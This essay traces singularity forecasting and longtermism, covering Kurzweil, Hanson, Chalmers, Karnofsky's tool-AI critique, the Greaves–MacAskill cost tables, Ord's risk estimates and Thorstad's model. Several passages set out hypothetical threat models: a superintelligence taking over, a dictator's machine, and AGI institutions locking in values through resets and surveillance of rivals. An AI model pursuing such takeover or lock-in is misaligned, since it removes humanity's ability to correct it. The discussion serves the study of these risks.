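In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that a brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. This comes to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He fitted a curve to his 49 machines, in which *C* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year *y*:

log<sub>10</sub> *C* = 6 × 3.4<sup>(*y* − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

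On this curve, $1,000 buys the power of one brain in 2023 and the power of ten billion brains in 2049. If the growth rate had stopped rising in 2000, the dates would be about 2028 and 2068. Assuming that growth keeps accelerating therefore brings the first date forward by about five years and the second by almost 20.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used a slightly lower estimate of the brain's power, 10<sup>16</sup>, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. He knew that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He expected scientists to get the software by scanning the brain, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and to have good models of its regions by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years for engineers to combine these models, and predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it has to converse well enough to be mistaken for a person.

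Kurzweil dated the Singularity by estimating how much machine intelligence the world would add in a year. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would add a billion times that. He considered this change profound enough to set the date at 2045.

Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045 by choosing a billion times human capacity as his threshold. If he had chosen equality with human capacity, his date would have been in the early 2030s. Nothing special happens to the growth curve in 2045, and Kurzweil himself wrote that growth stays finite and only looks like a rupture to people with today's brains.

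The hardware curve also proved too steep. In 2023 a leading graphics card cost about $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second at standard precision. That is about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> per $1,000, or 1/400 of the 2001 curve's prediction. Cards are faster at the lower precision that neural networks can use, but not fast enough to close the gap.

### Merging with the machines

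Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them, adding artificial parts to their brains until nobody could draw a clear line between the two. He thought someone whose mind had become software could keep backup copies and move to new hardware, and so might live for as long as they maintained the files.

Kurzweil saw a problem with the idea of surviving as a computer copy of his brain. If someone scanned his brain while he slept and ran the copy on a computer, the original Kurzweil would still be in bed, and he would not agree to die just because the copy existed. But if surgeons replaced his brain a few cells at a time, he would feel like the same person after every operation, yet the result would be the same as copying him and destroying the original. Kurzweil left the puzzle unsolved, although his hope of living forever depends on the answer.

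He was also less worried than Yudkowsky or Bostrom. He accepted that new technologies could be dangerous and supported regulation and defensive research, but he called the Singularity "not a grave danger to be avoided" and thought it was the goal of civilisation. In the 2005 book he argued that machine intelligence would reflect human values because it would develop within human society. This is plausible for a person with implants or an accurate copy of a human brain, but much less so for a machine that engineers build in some other way.

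### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998) saw a different pattern in the past. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a few months before the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay, he told the Extropians' list that the world economy seemed to have grown in a series of exponential modes. Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a much faster mode takes over.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from population figures and assumed that people lived close to subsistence until recently. His preferred version missed the data by an average of 1.7%. A hyperbolic curve like the one in the doomsday paper missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Part of the better fit comes from having more constants to adjust.

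Hanson presented simpler figures in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Mode | Doubling time, model of 2000 | Doubling time, article of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The two figures for industry differ because, in the model, the present economy is halfway through a slow transition and has not yet reached the full speed of industry. According to the 2008 figures, farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies grew about 60 times as fast as farming ones. Dividing 15 years by these numbers gives three weeks and three months, so the article's shorter range is presumably based on the 6.3-year figure. An economy that doubled every month would grow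 about 4,000-fold in a year.

To estimate when the next mode might start, Hanson counted how many times output had doubled in each earlier one. By this measure the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as the growth of animal brains did, the next mode would start in about 2072. Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. Industry's estimated doubling time was still 6.4 years, but the date when industry would dominate moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates.

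Hanson thought only something that affected the whole economy could cause such a jump. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so his candidate was machines that could do most human work, probably software copies of human brains. A factory could make these far faster than parents can raise children, and they would get cheaper as computers did. They would not have to be more intelligent than people, so Hanson's new mode does not require an intelligence explosion. It does not require Kurzweil's constant acceleration either. The IEEE Spectrum article points out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous changes in technology, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of progress that doubles every decade.

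Hanson's forecast is weak because it rests on two transitions, or three if the growth of brains counts. He became more careful about it over time. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), he admitted that he was basically predicting a "singularity" within a century, but in a later abstract he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a faster mode. When the 2008 article appeared with the words "I expect", he complained on Overcoming Bias that his last draft had said such a change "may" come.

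### Reading dates off curves

Kurzweil supported his claim about overall progress with a list of milestones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, humans took millions, early tools took tens of thousands, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. But people know far more about recent history, so they list more of its events. A historian would include the web and leave out an equally useful improvement in stone tools 300,000 years ago, because nobody knows about it. The gaps between milestones would then shrink towards the present even if the true rate of change had been constant. Kurzweil's best evidence is the data on computer prices, which avoid this problem but cover only one technology.

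A quantity on an S-curve still grows at 99% of its original exponential rate when it has reached 1% of its ceiling, so a forecaster who looks only at the curve can't tell that growth will stop after another hundredfold increase. The physicist Theodore Modis thought Kurzweil had mistaken S-curves for exponentials. Kurzweil answered that a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limit. This had happened four times in computing, but it doesn't happen in every field. After the 1969 Moon landing, no new method kept space travel improving at the same pace.

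The neuroscientist David Linden objected to the 2029 date in particular, arguing that Kurzweil confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it. Scanners may improve exponentially while understanding grows only steadily, much as cheap gene sequencing has not brought equally fast growth in knowledge of what genes do. Engineers have since built machines that converse fluently by training them on huge amounts of text, without first working out how the brain does it. The date may therefore prove roughly right even though Kurzweil's reasoning was wrong.

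Kurzweil's predictions can also be tested, because his 1999 book made many for 2009. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, found the existing ratings unsatisfactory and asked nine volunteers to judge 172 statements from the book. In the results he published in January 2013, 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false.

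Even 42% is respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead. Kurzweil was right that people would mainly use portable computers, for example, but wrong that they would dictate most of their text. Several of his misses, such as telephones that translate speech, became common some years later. This suggests that he was better at predicting which technologies would arrive than when, although his curves were meant to predict the dates.

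### The Summits

In May 2006 the Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler and More spoke there. The organisers also invited sceptics, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The Summit became an annual event, held in the San Francisco area or New York. Yudkowsky presented his three schools at the 2007 Summit. By 2012 the speakers included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, whose work had little to do with superintelligence.

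Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, helped pay for the first Summit and spoke at several of them. In 2006 he offered to match $100,000 of donations to the institute, and by 2013 he had given it more than $1 million. At the 2009 Summit he said his greatest worry was that the Singularity would take too long, because he thought rich countries needed rapid technological growth to stay prosperous. The institute's researchers were far more worried that it would arrive before anyone had made it safe.

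The Summits introduced people to one another as well as to the ideas. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel through the 2010 Summit, and he became one of the first investors in DeepMind, their AI company. In a GiveWell transcript (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, told Holden Karnofsky that he valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread ideas about AI safety.

The meetings also tied the institute to Kurzweil in the public's mind. Horgan admits that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. The mistake was understandable, since both men spoke at the same conference and used the word "Singularity" for what they expected.

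### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Summit, and the invitation prompted him to write a paper. Academics had mostly ignored the subject, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to make Good's argument precise enough for them to examine. He defined three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

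1. People will build AI within centuries, unless a defeater stops them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again with that exception.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive within centuries, unless a defeater prevents it.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers includes disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of interest in going further, and deliberate prevention. His conclusion is therefore compatible with people deciding to stop the Singularity, whereas Vinge had insisted that if it can happen, it will.

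For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise requires AI to come from a method that people can extend. Brain simulation may not qualify, because a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain would still produce only an ordinary mind. Machine learning probably does, since researchers can improve the learning program or train it longer.

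The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers acknowledges this possibility. He identifies where the uncertainty lies, but the thesis remains an assumption, as it was for Good.

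Someone might also deny that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. Chalmers replies that the argument works with any ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would then matter only if it brought other abilities people care about, such as doing science or taking over the world.

In a post on the website of IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ when he gave the argument as a talk. The published paper defines all three, but its definition of AI++ relies on the distance from a person to a mouse, and it doesn't say how to measure that. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The paper drew 26 commentaries, and Chalmers published a reply to them.

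### Karnofsky's critique

GiveWell's readers kept asking whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on its blog (GiveWell 2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He did not think the Singularity Institute was a good use of donations, but he planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

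Two years later, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why he still would not recommend the institute. His first objection to its goal of building a Friendly AI was that there would be no chance to test the machine and correct mistakes. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the argument that the machine was safe.

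Karnofsky then argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would also drive the car. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and he saw no reason why AGI should be different. People could use a tool AGI to work out how to make an agent safe, so the institute's research might prove unnecessary.

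Karnofsky also thought the institute had many of the habits of an ineffective organisation. Some supporters had told him that the institute's mission was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument, and noted that prominent people at the institute did too. Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on this argument. Although he rejected the institute as a charity, he considered existential risk a promising area for philanthropy.

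According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most upvoted article ever on LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, had read a draft and largely agreed with it. He thought the complaints were either correct, particularly about past management, or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he listed reforms such as consolidated bank accounts and a strategic plan. When he telephoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky added that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

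Yudkowsky did not accept the argument about tools, replying that calling a program a tool "sounds safer" but does little to simplify the mathematics of a safe design. Another commenter pointed out that people would get the most from an AGI by following plans too complicated for them to understand, and would then have no real check on it.

A systems administrator in the same discussion said that when one of his programs answered a question reliably, he gave it the power to act on the answer so that it would stop interrupting him. Companies have since done much the same with language models, which at first only answered questions and now also write and run software for their users. Karnofsky was right that very capable systems could begin as tools, but the administrator better understood how long people would keep them that way.

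### Giving up the word

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded in 2008 to teach executives and entrepreneurs about new technologies. The institute also agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

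The new name was therefore partly a condition of a sale, but the institute's writers were moving away from the word anyway. Muehlhauser changed the title of his online book from *Facing the Singularity* to *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. In 2013 Yudkowsky warned readers not to confuse an intelligence explosion with a general speed-up of the economy or technology, which people by then often called a "Singularity". He had tried to keep these ideas apart in 2007 while still using the word for all of them.

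Bostrom explained in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) why he avoided the word "singularity". People had used it in many different senses, and it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he thought he could be clearer without the word. He had complained about its several meanings in 1998, but then he only asked Vinge to say which one he intended.

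Bostrom kept Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" and described its speed with a simple formula. A machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. A fast takeoff needs a great deal of effort, low resistance or both. Kurzweil had used his curves to predict a year, but doing so with Bostrom's formula would require measuring the resistance.

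## How longtermism formed and what it took over, 2009 to 2025

While the Singularity Institute was running its Summits, a few philosophers in Oxford were working out how much good people could do by giving money away. Longtermism formed after they met the people who worried about existential risk. The philosophers already had moral reasons, independent of any forecast about AI, to care about distant strangers and human extinction. They got most of their later beliefs about AI from the people who worried about existential risk.

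### A pond and two wars

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries should also give up luxuries to save children abroad. Ord and MacAskill acted on this idea in November 2009, when they launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. At first it focused on global poverty. MacAskill's later claim that future people count extends Singer's argument from distance in space to distance in time.

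Parfit, who taught at Oxford, supplied the argument about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984, so the second war would have killed only 48 million more than the first, but those 48 million could have rebuilt. Parfit pointed out that the Earth would remain habitable for at least a billion years, while civilisation was only a few thousand years old, so the second war might prevent nearly all of human history.

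The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover and that it matters if future people never come to exist, but it assumes nothing about AI. Parfit also believed that he lived at a decisive time. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" (both cited in MacAskill 2020, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*). In a 2015 talk sponsored by Giving What We Can, he said that humanity might be the only intelligent life in the observable universe and could still die out before spreading through the galaxy. He wanted people to settle other planets as insurance. Longtermists could therefore have learned to see the present as decisive without reading anything about the Singularity.

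### How the two groups met

Ord belonged to both groups, since he also worked at Bostrom's institute. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, brought in programmers and students who had read about Friendly AI, and many of them took up effective altruism after the movement chose its name in 2011. The groups also shared donors. Tallinn, who gave money to the Singularity Institute, helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Karnofsky refused to recommend the Singularity Institute that year, but in 2017 Open Philanthropy, which he led, awarded its successor $3.75 million.

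Nick Beckstead carried ideas between the groups more directly. As a philosophy student at Rutgers University, he helped set up an American chapter of Giving What We Can. His doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's path over the coming millions and billions of years. Greaves and MacAskill name it as a forerunner of their paper and say it starts from somewhat broader assumptions than Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Beckstead assumed, roughly, that improving one period of history improves history as a whole, however well the other periods go. He also wrote about "trajectory changes", his term for lasting improvements unrelated to extinction. He later worked at Bostrom's institute and then at Open Philanthropy.

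In 2013 Singer, Beckstead and Matt Wage published an essay in favour of work to prevent human extinction. But in 2021 Singer warned that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern is dangerous, because it can make every present problem look tiny.

These people had no convenient name for what they believed. They often said they were interested in reducing existential risk, but that phrase left out ways to improve a future that was going to happen anyway. Ord and MacAskill coined "longtermism" around 2017, the year Greaves became the first director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

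### What $100 could buy

Greaves and MacAskill's formal case for strong longtermism compares the good society could buy for the far future with the most it can reliably buy for the present. They define the far future as everything from about 100 years after a decision. Their benchmark for the present is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They leave out any effects the bednets may have centuries later.

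Since most effects fade, Greaves and MacAskill look for what they call persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligence with fixed goals could be another. If an action makes the world more likely to enter a good persistent state than a bad one, its effects don't fade. They calculate the benefit of several such actions under three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The lowest estimate assumes that people never leave Earth and that no computer program is ever conscious.

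| Use of $100 | Lives if 10<sup>24</sup> people are expected | Lives if 10<sup>18</sup> | Lives if 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, bednets are far more effective than asteroid detection and slightly more effective than pandemic preparation, but AI safety is still 4,000 times as effective as bednets. The case for strong longtermism therefore does not have to assume space settlement or digital minds, though without them AI safety is the only one of these options that supports it.

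The AI figures come from two judgements. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. On those assumptions, the $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one part in a trillion for every $100. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the value of AI safety work. They cite surveys for the size of the risk, including one of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%, but the surveys didn't cover how much risk $1 billion would remove. The asteroid figures, by contrast, start from a NASA survey with a known cost.

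On the lowest population estimate, spending on AI safety would do less good than spending on bednets if $1 billion prevented fewer than one in 400,000 of the catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill think such pessimism is unreasonable but accept that the issue is contentious. They also discuss a hypothetical longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the spread of Christianity by force when the best choice was to hasten the scientific revolution. They reply that people can only act rationally on what they know, and can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. This reply defends the decision to act but gives no reason to think modern estimates are closer to the truth than medieval ones.

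Focusing on AI also makes the argument more persuasive to readers who reject total utilitarianism. On a person-affecting view, extinction doesn't deprive the people it prevents from being born. But if a superintelligence would take power and fill the galaxy with workers, the future population would be huge with or without the takeover, and on most moral theories it matters how well those workers live. People who expect the future to be bad overall also have a reason to support safety work, since it could make the future less bad. This reasoning doesn't apply if a machine kills everyone and builds only unconscious equipment, because nobody would be left to be better or worse off.

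This part of the paper shows most clearly what longtermists took from the earlier tradition. Greaves and MacAskill trace the idea that advanced AI could be a turning point to Turing and Good, and they name Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the people concerned about it. Their takeover scenario follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They add a scenario in which a dictator gets superintelligence first, conquers the world and passes control to a machine that shares his ideology. Research on making AI obedient would not help in this case, because the machine works as he intended.

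Greaves and Tarsney later pointed out, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of risks and choices. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, people don't have to be longtermists to worry about the largest risks from AI, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify the same concern.

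### Ord's odds

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave general readers probabilities of existential catastrophe in the coming century. He put the total chance at one in six and compared it to Russian roulette.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
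| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |

AI accounts for about 60% of the total existential risk in Ord's table. In 2002, Bostrom had ranked badly programmed superintelligence below both nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology. The misuse of nanotechnology had also been Yudkowsky's reason for wanting to build superintelligence quickly. Ord's table has no separate entry for nanotechnology.

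The figure for natural causes has the best support. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and if natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, because no such record exists. Ord presented his numbers as his own judgement, to be taken as rough orders of magnitude, but readers can easily forget this when they see all the risks in one table.

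### How values could last for millions of years

Ord's idea of an existential catastrophe included a permanently bad civilisation as well as extinction. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, asked whether any civilisation could really keep the same values for that long. Shulman had earlier worked at the Singularity Institute. They argue that AGI would make this possible in four steps:

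1. **Store the goal.** People can't ask the writers of the Bible what they think of a new technology. But an institution could store entire artificial minds that understand its goal, and consult them about new cases. Backup copies would protect them from decay. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong 0.03% of the time, and among five copies 0.001%.
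2. **Replace the staff.** Human officials have aims of their own, whereas AGI systems could do all the work and share the institution's goal. The builders would have to solve a fairly easy version of the alignment problem, since machines of human ability would be enough. The machines could also be slow and expensive if the institution was able to ban competitors.
3. **Stop the goal from drifting.** Machines that learn about the world might change their values as they do so. The institution could reset them often, start a fresh copy of the original mind for each difficult question, and have several copies check one another. As a last resort, it could forbid any philosophical inquiry that unsettled its beliefs.
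4. **Keep control.** If the institution already dominated the world, it could spread copies of itself across the Earth and later into space, use energy sources that don't need sunlight, and watch anyone who might build a rival.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goal for millions of years and plausibly for trillions, unless it met powerful aliens. They are more confident about storing the goal and keeping control than about aligning the machines and preventing drift.

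The collapse of past regimes is only weak evidence against this argument. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because foreign armies defeated it, and other regimes fell when soldiers changed sides or an ageing ruler died. A world government run by loyal machines would have none of these problems. But ageing may matter less than people suppose. The paper cites an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without it.

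Majority votes help only if the copies make different mistakes. If every copy misunderstands the goal in the same subtle way, they will all vote for the same error, and the institution will preserve it. The worry about lock-in therefore remains, since a mistaken goal could last as long as the intended one.

Bostrom's track hypothesis of 1998 reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He simply claimed that a superintelligence would not change its fundamental values, while *AGI and Lock-in* treats value drift as an engineering problem and proposes ways to control it. The later paper's argument also doesn't depend on superintelligence. Bostrom thought that only a few values were plausible candidates, whereas the later paper argues that people could lock in almost any values they chose. Bostrom assumed that one set of values would win. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead discuss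 what a dominant institution could do if one existed, and argue that one could arise if most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up.

They say much less about whether anyone would do this. One of their arguments is that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each century, it will enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability reaches 63% after 100,000 years and more than 99.9% after a million. The chance might fall over time, but they reply that a society that had permanently made lock-in unlikely would already have stabilised an important feature of itself. Some stability could also be good, and people might want to lock in basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could end civilisation.

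### Why high risk can make the future worth less

A high estimate of existential risk seems to make preventing it more important. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a model by Ord and the researcher Thomas Adamczewski to show that this may be wrong. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is

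*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing the risk in later centuries. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Surviving it brings the value of this century plus everything expected afterwards, which comes to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

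*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Removing a tenth of this century's extinction risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether that risk is 20% or 0.1%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to prevent but a shorter future to save, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards.

Thorstad tried several ways to recover the enormous numbers. If each century's value is proportional to its place in the series, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half the value of the present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 times that value when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the century's place, the gains are 4.5 and about 50,000 times the present century's value. Either way, people who think the risk is low have more reason to reduce it. Even removing a tenth of the risk from every future century gains only five-ninths of a century's value if the risk starts at 20%.

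The numbers become very large if humanity is living through a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested the idea and the name. If the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and *q* in every century after that, the gain is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup> × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the perils, and it is always less than *fv*. The rest is the benefit of reaching safety, which can be huge if *q* is tiny and *N* is small. Thorstad gets the following results for removing a tenth of this century's risk when *r* is 20%.

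| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

So someone who thinks that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value has to expect safety soon. In a later version, *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad calls this expectation a questionable empirical assumption.

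Thorstad's model is a much better objection to claims of astronomical value than to existential-risk work in general, because a century of human life is worth a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is ten billion lives per century. If $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, as they assume, and AI makes up 60% of the total risk, as in Ord's table, then the spending removes 0.6% of the total risk (*f* = 0.006). The gain is 60 million lives, or six for every $100, 240 times as many as bednets save. This result doesn't require a time of perils, but it still depends on the guess about what $1 billion can achieve.

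Sagan and Ord hoped that the risk would fall this far as humanity became wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts short on detail. If nations acted together, each would weigh everyone's safety, not only that of its own citizens. But large nations already contain 5% or more of the world's population, so this could make safety at most about 20 times as important to them. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety because they value extra consumption less. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the danger, whereas most people who expect high risk blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but on Ord's figures natural risks are less than a thousandth of the total.

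That leaves AI, which Thorstad mentions in a footnote but sets aside as too complicated for the paper. A benevolent superintelligence in charge of the world might be able to manage every other danger. This is Bostrom's good singleton, and Yudkowsky hoped to build a Friendly AI that would do the same job. Such an AI would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Even a risk of 0.01% per century gives only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, and the risk would have to stay that low for about as long as the institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* last. A longtermist who relies on this solution therefore needs a kind of stability that would be disastrous if the wrong people or systems were in control.

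### Is this the most influential time?

A longtermist can think that a later century will matter more than this one. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) found it striking that longtermists so often believed both that the far future matters most and that they were living at its turning point. He had the impression that many longtermists he knew thought the second belief was more than 30% likely to be true.

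MacAskill's paper of the following year traces this belief to the time of perils and to the view, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it fix their values forever. He defines the influence of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a given sum directly then, rather than investing it. If later people will have better opportunities or know more, longtermists should save. At a 5% real return, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the economy grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the fund, the fund's share of world wealth rises sevenfold over the same period.

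MacAskill argued that people should start by giving the turning-point belief a very low probability. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With 100 trillion people, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the belief by a factor of about ten million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance favours its conclusion by a factor of about three, and the arguments for value lock-in are informal.

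He also found the belief suspicious. If someone deals a supposedly shuffled pack in perfect order, they more likely failed to shuffle it than got lucky. Likewise, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment ever have probably made a mistake. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, urged him to conquer the other states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

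He also argued from history that an educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the far future would have done better to pass their money on to us, because people then knew little science and could have done nothing about asteroids. If knowledge and opportunities keep improving, our successors will likewise be able to do more good with our money than we can.

MacAskill considered two replies. The first was that the present need only be enormously influential, not the most influential time. He answered that longtermists should still save their money for a better time if one is coming, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view implies none can come after superintelligence. The second was that only the next thousand years or so matter, since no fund will last much longer. He accepted that this makes the belief far more plausible, but still thought it unlikely that people today can do more than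 anyone else in the coming millennium.

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) rejected both of MacAskill's main arguments and found his definition of influence ambiguous. MacAskill's very low starting probability seems hard to defend, because we know that we live early, while everyone is still on one planet, and so are not a random sample of all the people who will ever live. Suppose that each century has a 1% chance of extinction or permanent lock-in, and that either would settle everything afterwards. The chance that this century is the decisive one is then 1%, however many people live later. This is well below what many longtermists believed, but raising it to 10% would take much less evidence than raising MacAskill's figure to 10%.

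MacAskill's historical argument also fails if the decisive event comes soon. A fund that would be 17,000 times larger in 200 years is no use to someone who wants to influence a machine that arrives in 20. He agreed that this century is a stronger candidate than most because it comes early, while people live on a single planet and growth is very fast. But he thought these facts also applied to the next few centuries, so they gave little reason to spend immediately.

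### Better futures

By 2025 MacAskill was treating the arrival of AGI as urgent. In March he and Fin Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and in August the research institute Forethought released *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill, some written with Moorhouse. *Better Futures* argues that longtermists have focused too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good the future will be if it does.

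Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will on average achieve 10% of the value it could have. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%. Ensuring instead that a surviving civilisation achieves its full value would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. The comparison covers the size of each problem, not how easily people can solve it, and depends heavily on the 10% figure.

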